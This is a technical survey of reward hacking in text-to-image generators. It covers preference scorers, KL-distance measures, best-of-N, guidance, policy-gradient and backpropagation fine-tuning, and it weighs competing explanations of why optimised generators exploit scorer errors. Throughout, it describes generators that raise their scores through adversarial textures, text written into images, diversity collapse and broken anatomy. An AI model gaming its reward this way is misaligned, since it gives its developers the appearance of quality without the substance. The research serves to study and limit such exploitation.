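# How the strength of optimisation against image scorers shapes exploitation: best-of-N, guidance, reinforcement learning and direct backpropagation

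## Image generators, image scorers and what counts as exploitation

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it to imitate a very large collection of captioned images. It then produces plausible pictures, but not always the ones people want. To improve on this, they often use an image scorer, or reward model, which is a program or second network that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number intended to measure quality. Optimising for a higher number improves the pictures up to a point. Past that point, the number keeps rising while the pictures stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, over-optimisation or exploitation. How soon it happens seems to depend on the optimisation method and how strongly it is applied, but researchers disagree about why.

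### From noise to image

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models or the related flow models. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes a forward process, which gradually adds random noise to a real image until only noise remains, and a reverse process, in which the network learns to undo this. To generate an image, the sampler runs only the reverse process. It starts with pure noise, x_T, and calls the network a few dozen times (often 50), removing some noise each time until it reaches a finished image, x₀. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion run both processes in a compressed representation and decode the result to pixels.

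At each step the network estimates the noise ε in the current noisy image xₜ. By construction xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε, where αₜ and σₜ are known weights for the picture and the noise, so the estimate of ε also yields an estimate of the finished picture:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜε) / αₜ

This is the one-step clean prediction, x̂₀. It is in effect an average over all the clean images that could lie behind xₜ. Early in sampling there are very many such images, so the average is blurry, and it sharpens as fewer remain possible. The sampler therefore mixes x̂₀ with slightly less noise than before to get xₜ₋₁, then calls the network again. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, scored these predictions along a 40-step run. Every prediction scored low up to about step 15, and the scores separated good images from bad ones only after step 30. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via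 Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, likewise found that early predictions often fall far outside the range of real images. This matters because several optimisation methods score x̂₀ instead of the final image x₀.

In a flow model, the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which xₜ should move. The common straight-line version uses xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, with t running from 1 down to 0. The velocity is then v = ε − x₀, and the clean prediction is x̂₀ = xₜ − tv.

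Samplers also differ in whether they add fresh noise during sampling. A deterministic sampler adds none, so a given prompt and starting noise always produce the same image. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used a deterministic sampler, DDIM, with 50 steps. A random sampler draws each xₜ₋₁ from a Gaussian distribution centred on the network's output. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) relied on a random sampler because policy-gradient training needs the probability of each step. That probability is easy to compute for a Gaussian, whereas nobody can compute the exact probability of a finished image. Backpropagation needs only a differentiable sampler, and Clark and colleagues found that a random one worked about as well as DDIM.

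### The scorers

The simplest scorer in wide use is the LAION aesthetic predictor. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and texts to vectors so that a picture and its caption are close together, and converts CLIP's vector for an image to a rating from 1 to 10. Black and colleagues describe a linear model fitted to 176,000 human ratings, and say that the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. *ReNO* (2024) describes an improved version that replaces the linear model with a small neural network. The score does not depend on the prompt, so an attractive image can score well even if it doesn't show what the prompt asked for.

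ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 learn from people's choices between images made for the same prompt. Training essentially fits a score r so that the probability of a person choosing image a over image b is 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), which is the Bradley–Terry model. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The fit also doesn't constrain scores for images unlike those that people compared, and optimisation can produce such images.

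For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues collected 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts from trained annotators and fitted BLIP, another vision-language network, to them. ImageReward matches human choices about 65% of the time, which is about as often as two annotators agree with each other. Its accuracy varies considerably with the type of prompt. *DPOK* (2023) reports 86% on prompts about colour, 80% on location, 74% on counting and 65% on complex prompts from real users.

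PickScore was instead trained on choices by people who had written the prompts themselves. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application where users typed a prompt and chose between two images, and fine-tuned CLIP on 583,747 of these examples. The scorer predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts who had not written the prompts. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on 798,090 choices by 57 hired workers. They used real photographs and images from nine generators because earlier collections relied heavily on Stable Diffusion.

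Detector checks test a narrower property, whether an image contains what the prompt specified. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses template prompts, such as a photo of three dogs, or of a red car and a blue bench. An object detector finds the objects, and simple rules check their number and relative position. The program then crops each object and greys out its background, and CLIP classifies the object's colour. An image passes only if every element is right. The verdicts agreed with annotators 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between annotators, though simple artistic renderings such as clip art confused the detector. The best generator in 2023 passed 61% of the time. By March 2026, *RAISE* (2026) had reached 0.94 on the 553 prompts without training the generator. The check doesn't measure whether the picture is pleasant to look at, and its pass/fail verdict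 supplies no useful gradient.

The remaining kind of scorer is a vision-language model (VLM), a general model that takes images and text and answers in text. Black and colleagues had a VLM describe each image and measured how closely the description matched the prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, scored images more directly, by the probability that the VLM answers "Yes" when asked whether this is a good image of the prompt. They then tested scorers on Winoground, where the task is to match images with captions that arrange the same things differently. Guessing gives 50%. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored 54% to 57%, and an off-the-shelf VLM scored 83%. HPSv3, which is that same VLM fine-tuned on human preferences, scored only 67%. Training a scorer to match human taste can evidently make it less accurate about what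 a picture contains.

### What counts as exploitation

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in scores while people judge the images to be worse or find undesirable patterns in them. A slightly wider definition, more useful for comparing methods, counts a rise in the optimised score as exploitation if people or held-out scorers rate the images as no better than before, or as worse. Held-out scorers, which took no part in the optimisation, are much cheaper than a panel of people but give weaker evidence. PickScore and HPSv2, for instance, both start from the same CLIP model, so an error inherited from CLIP could raise both scores together.

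The mildest form of exploitation is drift in style or saturation. When Black and colleagues optimised for the LAION score, naturalistic animals turned into artistic drawings, which is unsurprising given that artworks were among the highest-rated images in its training data. Clark and colleagues found that optimising for HPSv2 made images more colourful and less photorealistic. Some users may like the result, in which case it is hardly exploitation. But they also saw richly detailed images for prompts that requested a simple drawing, and this mismatch is hard to justify as a matter of taste.

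Diversity collapse is worse because each image may look fine on its own, and a scorer that rates images one at a time cannot detect that they are all alike. In Clark and colleagues' runs on the LAION score, the images improved at first and then converged on nearly the same picture. Randomly disabling 95% of the scorer's units during training, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not prevent this.

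Another form of exploitation is broken anatomy and broken objects. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro separately against a preference scorer, a detector, a VLM-based scorer and a combination of the first two. Every run produced such faults, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. They also assembled 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with visible faults. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68% of pairs, HPS in 53%, and the LAION predictor in 42%, which is worse than chance.

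In the most severe grade, the image loses all recognisable content, which Kang and colleagues call semantic collapse. When Black and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress, the generator ended up producing high-frequency noise. These grades rank the damage, but a run can reach one without passing through the others.

Some exploits are also adversarial outputs, meaning that the scorer is plainly wrong about an image that a person reads without difficulty. For example, when Black and colleagues used a VLM to reward a generator for showing the right number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. They classify this as over-optimisation. Clark and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately set out to make pictures of mice that a classifier would label as cats. They got mouse shapes with cat-like textures, and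 treated this as a separate application from reward hacking.

The turtles and the mice both fit the narrow sense given here. Oversaturated pictures do not, since they really have the vivid colour that the scorer rewards. Broken anatomy is a borderline case, because the scorer fails to detect a fault but does not misidentify anything. The noise images do not qualify either, because they really are hard to compress. The mistake there is treating file size as something worth maximising, so even the most ruined images need not be adversarial. Researchers also draw the outer boundary of reward hacking differently. *PAST* (2026) counts a lack of diversity as reward hacking in itself, whereas a definition that depends on people judging images worse could miss a generator that has collapsed to a single attractive picture.

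### How hard is the optimisation?

Researchers can measure the strength of optimisation by computing time or by the number of reward queries, each of which is an evaluation of the scorer on one image. They can also use the score attained, but this is meaningful only within a single scorer, and even then it can depend on the implementation. Clark and colleagues report that the aesthetic results first published for DDPO, Black and colleagues' policy-gradient method, came from a faulty implementation, and give a corrected score of 7.4 after 50,000 queries.

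The remaining measure is distance from the base model, the generator as it was before any optimisation. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the optimised model produces image x with probability p(x) and the base model with probability q(x), then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence of the optimised model from the original is the average, over images the optimised model produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each image has become. It is zero only if the two models behave identically, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

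Because p(x) is impractical to compute for a diffusion model, Kang and colleagues, among others, add up the KL divergences of the individual denoising steps. For two Gaussian steps with the same spread s, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2s². The sum is an upper bound on the divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images. Clark and colleagues instead use the squared difference between the two models' noise estimates at the last step, which takes less compute. With a deterministic sampler, s is zero and the formula is undefined. KL figures from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

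An invented example shows that two models with the same score can diverge from the base model by very different amounts. Suppose that for some prompt the base model produces paintings a tenth of the time and photographs otherwise, and that a scorer gives every painting 7 and every photograph 5. Two optimised models both score exactly 7. The first produces only paintings, as varied as the base model's. Each painting is ten times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The second always produces the same painting, which the base model would produce once in a million attempts, so its divergence is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

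Kang and colleagues compared methods with equal budgets of queries to the LAION predictor. A policy-gradient method with a KL penalty reached a score of 6.63. SEIKO, which backpropagates through a learned copy of the scorer, reached 7.80, and their own method, which also uses a learned copy, reached 7.87. Despite this small difference, their method averaged 1.14 on ImageReward, which was held out as a check, while SEIKO averaged −1.69. Comparing methods by query count also favours those that use a learned copy, because calls to the copy aren't counted.

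Researchers can also adjust the strength of optimisation after training. Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two small matrices, A and B, so that a layer computes Wx + BAx. Clark and colleagues showed that multiplying BA by a number between 0 and 1 moves the model part of the way back to the base model without another training run.

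### Four methods and three explanations

Best-of-N draws N images from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reward guidance keeps the generator's weights fixed and uses the scorer's gradient to adjust each denoising step or, in a variant called noise optimisation, the starting noise. Policy-gradient fine-tuning changes the weights to make denoising runs that ended in high scores more likely. It needs only the value of the score. Direct backpropagation also changes the weights, by differentiating the score through the sampling steps.

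One explanation of why these methods exploit scorers at different rates is that the score becomes less reliable as images move further from what the base model learned to imitate. If so, two methods at the same KL divergence from the base model should produce about the same amount of exploitation. A second explanation is that the scorer's gradient matters most, because it points towards whatever change raises the score fastest, including changes that no person would consider an improvement. Methods that use the scorer's gradient should then produce more exploitation than best-of-N or policy gradients, even at the same KL divergence. A third explanation is that exploitation depends mainly on how common the scorer's errors are and how easily a generator can reach them. In that case, replacing the scorer should change the outcome more than replacing the method.

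## The view that distance from the base model decides

On this view, exploitation starts once the optimised model has moved far enough from the base model to produce images unlike those the scorer learned from, and the four methods differ mainly in how fast they move the model away. In 2023, Black and colleagues described over-optimisation as reaching high reward while "moving too far away from the pretraining distribution to be useful". *iADD* (2026) gives the same reason for keeping a generator close to a reference model.

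An inequality supports the idea. Suppose the base model produces some kind of exploit, say a texture that the scorer overrates, with probability ε. A model that produces it with probability p must then have a KL divergence from the base model of at least

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)]

whatever else it does. If the base model produces the exploit once in a million images, a model that produces it half the time is at least 6.2 nats away. No optimiser gets there on less, with or without the scorer's gradient. A limit on KL is therefore a limit on how often rare exploits can appear, which a limit on reward queries or computing time is not. Common exploits are another matter. One that already appears in a tenth of the base model's images can take over completely for 2.3 nats.

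### The best distribution at a given distance

If distance is what matters, a sensible optimiser should get as much score as it can for each nat. Let q be the base model's distribution of images for some prompt, r(x) the score of image x, and β a positive number that sets the price of a nat in units of score. The objective is

J(p) = Σₓ p(x) r(x) − β KL(p ‖ q)

*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) derives the solution for image diffusion models. It is the base distribution reweighted by the exponential of the score:

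p\*(x) = q(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σₓ q(x) exp(r(x)/β)

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives r(x) = β ln[p\*(x)/q(x)] + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term does not depend on p. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the only optimum. p\* also has the highest mean score of any distribution at the same distance from q, because one with a higher mean score at that distance would have a higher J. Lowering β from a large value towards zero therefore traces a frontier of the highest mean score obtainable at each KL divergence from q.

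In the earlier example of paintings (a tenth of the base model's images, scoring 7) and photographs (scoring 5), the optimum has 23% paintings with β = 2, 45% with β = 1 and 86% with β = 0.5. The paintings stay as varied as before, since they all have the same score and so get the same weight. The collapsed model that always drew one painting is not optimal for any β, because it is 11.5 nats further from the base model than the model that draws varied paintings and scores no higher.

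*Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents best-of-N, reward guidance and several search methods as different ways of approximating p\*. Policy-gradient training with a KL penalty has the same target. If nothing else mattered, the methods would share a single setting, and they would differ in exploitation only because they used different values of it.

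Fine-tuning a diffusion model does not reach p\* automatically, though, because training changes the denoising steps but not the starting noise, and some starting noises lead to better images than others. A penalty on the steps gives the right balance among the images that can follow from each starting noise, but not between starting noises. *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (2025) names two remedies: optimising the starting noise as well, or using a "memoryless" schedule, which adds so much fresh noise during sampling that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise.

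### Best-of-N as an approximation

Best-of-N gets close to this frontier without any training. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, keeps the picker, which chooses among the N images, apart from the judge, the person or model that decides whether the chosen image is good. The separation matters because the picker's own score can only rise with N, on average, whether or not the images improve. (On most of Bhatnagar's prompts, though not those that specify positions, the best of 16 base images was about as good as one image from a fine-tuned model.)

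Let u be the share of the base model's images that score below image x. For x to win, the other N − 1 draws must all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws could have been x. Hence

p_N(x) = N u^(N−1) q(x)

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, set this formula beside p\*. Both multiply the base probability by something that rises with the score. The KL divergence is the average of ln(N u^(N−1)) over the winning images. For the largest of N uniform random numbers the average of ln u is −1/N, so

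KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This comes to 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 5.93 at N = 1,024. The formula assumes nothing about the scorer except that it never gives two images the same score, so ranking images by a meaningless function of their pixels would move the distribution just as far.

Ties can make the formula overstate the divergence. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to come up twice. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit. They add that *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to continuous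 outputs such as those of diffusion models. Although images almost never repeat, a detector can give many of them the same verdict. If it passes half of the base model's images and the picker breaks ties at random, even best-of-1,024 moves the distribution by at most 0.69 nats.

How close best-of-N comes to the frontier depends on the measure. Gui and colleagues measured how often the scorer prefers the chosen image to a fresh one from the base model. For best-of-N this rate is N/(N + 1), which is within one percentage point of the highest possible rate at the same KL. The gap is larger for the mean score. Suppose the base model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying its density, proportional to exp(−r²/2), by exp(r/β) gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and mean 1/β. Its KL divergence from the original is (1/β)²/2,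 so its mean is √(2 KL). The best of 16 draws has a mean score of 1.77, while the reweighted distribution at the same KL of 1.835 has a mean of √(2 × 1.835), or about 1.92.

| N | KL (nats) | Mean score, best-of-N | Mean score, exponential reweighting at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25 | 3.44 |

Best-of-N gets more than 90% of the available gain in each row. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows a case where best-of-N stays far from the frontier until N is about 50. Choosing among the N samples at random, with probabilities that rise with their scores, closes the gap.

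### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The mathematics so far concerns only the score being optimised. Whether true quality also follows distance has to be tested by experiment, and the experiment that most people cite used language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" scorer with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold scorer. They optimised with best-of-N and with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, which they ran mostly without a KL penalty.

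The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d = √KL, with the base model's score set to zero, and fitted a curve for each method:

best-of-N: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve was chosen using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). It peaks at d = a/(2b). The reinforcement-learning curve bends more slowly because ln d grows more slowly than d.

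The constants a and b correspond to two ways a scorer can fail. Suppose that a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of the 1.77 gained by best-of-16 in the example above is then real, and half is noise. Stronger optimisation keeps the same proportion, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues connect this proportional shortfall with a. They attribute falls in true quality mainly to answers leaving the range on which the proxy was trained, where its scores track quality less closely. This is the mechanism behind the distance view, and b measures it.

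Some of their other results fit the view well. Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL, although the larger one started out better. But b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so the distance at which quality peaks depends partly on the scorer. The gold scorer is also a model of the same family as the proxies, and the experiment can't detect any gap between its labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues didn't test reward guidance or backpropagation through the scorer.

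### Later corrections, and what there is on images

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement-learning curve on language-model methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate scorer, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The curve fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well, so these results give little support for the exact shape of either.

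A more substantial revision came in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far optimisation can usefully go when the scorer has learned from M comparisons. In their model true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. They proved that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

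σ √(2 min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit is the √(2 KL) of the Gaussian example, which also caps the gain in true reward, whatever the method. The second limit comes from the data, and moving further from the base model beyond it brings no improvement. The useful distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons increases it by about 0.69 nats. Doubling N adds the same distance once N is large, so N can grow roughly in proportion to the data.

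Aouad and colleagues again used language models, with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score closely followed the square root of ln M for both best-of-N and exponential reweighting, which is good evidence that the two methods behave similarly. It is weaker evidence about training, since the experiments reweighted a pool of 8,192 sampled answers per prompt and did not train a generator. The result also changes the claim about distance, because how many nats are too many depends on how much the scorer has learned.

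Nobody seems to have repeated Gao and colleagues' curve fitting on an image generator. The evidence from image models is looser but points the same way. In *GRPO-Guard* (2025), policy-gradient training of flow models made the optimised scores climb quickly while the gold scores fell sharply, but the comparison follows training time rather than KL. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) tracked KL and reports that large values usually accompany severe reward hacking. In one unstable run with a reward for legible text, the generator ended up producing only plain words on flat backgrounds. In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), a model kept near its base matched an unconstrained model's GenEval score of 0.95 and produced better-looking images.

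Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) come closer to comparing methods in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with one scorer in two ways: supervised training on the 10 highest-scoring of 100 images per prompt, and policy-gradient training with DDPO. Human raters found that both improved the match to the prompt, but that image quality held up only under supervised training. Kim and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is the more powerful optimiser. It may well have moved the model further from the base model, as the distance view would suggest, but the two runs were not matched for KL, so the result does not separate the effect of distance from that of other differences between them.

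### Does one scale fit all methods?

Gao and colleagues themselves supplied the main objection to the idea that equal distance means equal exploitation. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for similar gains, and reached a much higher KL before over-optimisation set in. The KL of best-of-N is only about ln N, whereas the KL of an unpenalised training run grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Changes unrelated to the score can add KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL.

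KL from the base model works better as a scale when the methods compared belong to the same family. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with a quite different reinforcement-learning algorithm on two language tasks and found almost the same score at each KL. But Gui and colleagues saw large differences in answer length that the estimated KL did not reflect, and they warn that models at the same KL may behave in radically different ways.

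Distance from the base model is harder to measure for image models. The usual sum of KL divergence over denoising steps is only an upper bound on the divergence between the final image distributions, so it can include changes in early steps that later steps undo. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the same penalty weight gives widely different solutions for different architectures. *WTF?!* (2026) compares KL with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far each sample has to move rather than how much likelier it becomes. On a one-dimensional normal distribution, the gap between the optima under the two distances grew almost fourfold as the rewarded region moved from two to five standard deviations out.

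A related complaint is that real methods miss the frontier they supposedly share. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, studied reward guidance in cases simple enough to solve exactly. Guidance should average over all the clean images that could follow from a noisy one, but in practice it uses one or a few. With a standard normal base distribution, a reward of −(x − 1)² and β = 1, exact reweighting gives a mean of 0.67 and a variance of 0.33. For guidance with one sample per step, their formulas give a mean of 1.08, which overshoots the target, and a variance of 0.14. This is less damaging to the distance view than it looks, because the guided solution is also farther from the base distribution, at 1.15 nats compared with 0.44 for the exact one. Guidance has gone more than twice as far as its setting implies, and the distance view allows methods to differ in this way.

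Kang and colleagues report image results that are hard to reconcile with this view. At equal LAION scores, the direct-backpropagation methods ReFL and DRaFT lost much more prompt match and diversity than their own method did, and adding KL penalties of various strengths to such baselines did not close the gap. But the methods were compared at equal scores rather than equal distances, and a method that uses KL less efficiently will be further from the base model at any given score.

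Defenders can make this reply precise. The KL divergence splits exactly into two parts:

KL(p ‖ q) = KL between the two distributions of scores + average KL among images with the same score

Best-of-N and exponential reweighting add nothing to the second part, because they treat images with the same score alike. Training can add a lot to it. Defenders of this view can therefore argue that only the first part measures optimisation against the scorer, and that reinforcement learning looked inefficient because the total included the second. Gao and colleagues' data give this some support. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak.

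This reply has a drawback, because the second part includes diversity collapse as well as waste. For the generator that always drew the same painting, the second part accounts for all 11.5 of the extra nats. Anyone who leaves those nats out to put the methods on one scale can no longer use distance to explain that failure.

Even the first part does not determine how much exploitation to expect. Suppose the exploit that the base model produces once in a million images scores far above everything else. Best-of-16 makes no image more than 16 times as likely, so it produces the exploit at most 16 times in a million. Exponential reweighting has no such limit, and at the same 1.84 nats it can produce the exploit in about one image in six. The rates differ by a factor of about 10,000, although both methods use the same base model and scorer and the second part is zero for both. With normally distributed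 scores, the two methods reached similar mean scores, 1.77 and 1.92. They differ so much here because the scorer mistakenly gives a rare image an extreme score, so how well KL predicts exploitation depends on whether the scorer makes errors of that kind.

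## The view that access to the scorer's gradient decides

If the base model produces an exploit once in a million images, best-of-16 will almost never find it, because it only selects from the 16 images it samples. A method that differentiates the scorer can instead change an image to raise its score. Backpropagation gives the rate at which the score would rise as each number in the image changed, and the optimiser can then change all the numbers together in the direction that raises the score fastest. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, hypothesised that ReFL and DRaFT, two methods of direct backpropagation, are more prone to reward hacking because of their "direct access to the gradients of the reward model". The hypothesis was meant to explain why human raters preferred the paper's own policy-gradient model, which had also trained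 on ordinary captioned images. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, hold the view more firmly and treat reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack.

In an adversarial attack on a classifier, the attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels and changes the image by a small step along it. The image looks the same to a person, but the classifier gives it a different label. Image scorers are similar neural networks, so they may well share this weakness. Training on human comparisons does little to constrain how the score changes with features that hardly differed between the compared images, such as the strength of a faint texture. If the score rises steeply with such a feature, this does no harm while the scorer only ranks ordinary images. But gradient ascent immediately follows the slope, because the scorer's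 gradient contains no information about which changes are likely under the base model.

### A linear scorer

The argument depends heavily on the number of dimensions, which is easy to see with a linear scorer. Stable Diffusion represents a 512 × 512 image by a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. Suppose the base model draws each number independently from a standard normal distribution, and the score of a latent x is r(x) = w·x, where w is a fixed vector of length 1. The scores of base images then also follow a standard normal distribution, so best-of-16 raises the score by 1.77 standard deviations on average, as before.

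The gradient of this score is w for every image. A typical latent has length √16,384 = 128, and moving it by a tenth of that length along w raises the score by 12.8 standard deviations. If the entries of w all have the same magnitude, each of the latent's 16,384 numbers changes by only 0.1, but the total gain is large because every change raises the score. In 16 dimensions, a move of the same relative size would gain only 0.4 standard deviations, whereas best-of-16 gains 1.77 in any number of dimensions. A standard normal variable exceeds 12.8 with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³⁸, so best-of-N would need about 10³⁷ draws to match the gain of 12.8.

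None of this contradicts the view that distance decides. Shifting a standard normal distribution by 12.8 moves it 12.8²/2 = 82 nats, about 45 times as far as best-of-16 does. Multiplying the base density by exp(12.8 w·x) gives exactly the shifted distribution, so the gradient move achieves the highest mean score possible at that distance. Best-of-10³⁷ would end up slightly further away, at about 84 nats. If distance decides, images should be bad at 82 nats however the optimiser got there. On this reading, the gradient matters only because it lets the optimiser cover a long distance with little computation.

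The comparison with best-of-N also overstates the advantage of gradient access. Because the score is linear, an optimiser without the gradient can work out w exactly from the scores of 16,384 well-chosen queries and then make the same move. The figure of 10³⁷ measures how badly independent sampling does in a case where learning from earlier samples, as policy-gradient training does, would help enormously.

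The example leaves out much of what makes real scorers exploitable. It doesn't model true quality, so we can't tell whether a gain of 12.8 is an improvement or an exploit. A real scorer is curved, so its gradient changes from image to image, and a direction that raises the score at first may stop raising it. Direct backpropagation also doesn't move latents freely. It changes weights that the generator uses for every prompt and every starting noise, so it can add to an image only what such a change can produce.

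The assumption that all the numbers vary equally also hides where the two views disagree. Suppose that half of the numbers, which might describe coarse layout, have a standard deviation of 1, and the other half, which might describe fine texture, have a standard deviation of 0.1. The scorer still weights them all equally, so its gradient points equally into both halves. The best move on the frontier multiplies each component of the gradient by the variance of that number, so it barely changes texture. Best-of-N does the same on average, since it can only choose among differences that the base model already produces. For the same gain in score, the plain gradient move uses about 25 times as many nats of KL, and 99% of its KL goes into texture, compared with 1% for the move on the frontier. If the scorer is least reliable about texture, because its training images hardly differed in texture,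 a gradient method will do more damage than best-of-N even at the same KL, which the distance view does not allow for.

### Where each method stops the gradient

Methods of direct backpropagation differ mainly in how much of the sampling run they differentiate. Count the denoising steps down from t = 50 to t = 1, and let θ stand for the trainable weights. The gradient of the score is then

dr/dθ = Σₜ (∂r/∂x₀) (∂x₀/∂xₜ₋₁) (∂xₜ₋₁/∂θ)

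The first factor is the scorer's gradient at the finished image. The middle factor describes how a change made at step t carries through the steps that follow, and the last is the direct effect of the weights on step t. A stop-gradient operation treats some xₜ as a constant, which removes the terms for all the earlier steps.

DRaFT, the basic method of Clark and colleagues, has no stop-gradient, so all 50 steps contribute to the gradient. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory needed to store every intermediate result for a single image at about a terabyte. Training LoRA matrices instead of the full weights roughly halves that. Gradient checkpointing, which stores only a few results and recomputes the others on demand, brings it down to 15 gigabytes.

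DRaFT-K stops the gradient at x_K. The sampler still runs all 50 steps and the scorer still rates the finished image, but only the last K steps contribute to the update. DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") refines DRaFT-1, in which only the final call to the network contributes. It treats the finished image as a constant, makes n copies, adds a little fresh noise to each, denoises each with one call and averages the resulting gradients. With n = 2, this adds about 10% to the computing time, and the model learns about twice as fast.

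ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, scores a one-step prediction of the clean image, x̂₀, instead of a finished image. It denoises without gradients up to a random step between the 30th and the 40th of 40, then makes one call with gradients to predict x̂₀. Xu and colleagues also kept training the model on ordinary captioned images to slow overfitting. AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, scores the finished image and stops the gradient at x_K, but draws a new K uniformly between 0 and 50 for each training step.

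Researchers have reported conflicting results from training on the last step alone. Xu and colleagues found it very unstable, with bad results, so they chose a random step for ReFL. Clark and colleagues trained on the last step alone, in a variant called DRaFT-1, and did slightly better than with ReFL. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, does not seem to explain their success, since DRaFT-1 performed almost identically with limits from 0.001 to 1,000.

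Clark and colleagues compared the variants on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using HPSv2 both to train the models and to score the results:

| Model | Steps that contribute to the gradient | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none (no fine-tuning) | 0.270 |
| DRaFT-50 | all 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-30 | last 30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT-10 | last 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | last 5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-1 | last one | 0.347 |
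| ReFL | one random late step | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-LV | last one, averaged over re-noised copies | 0.354 |

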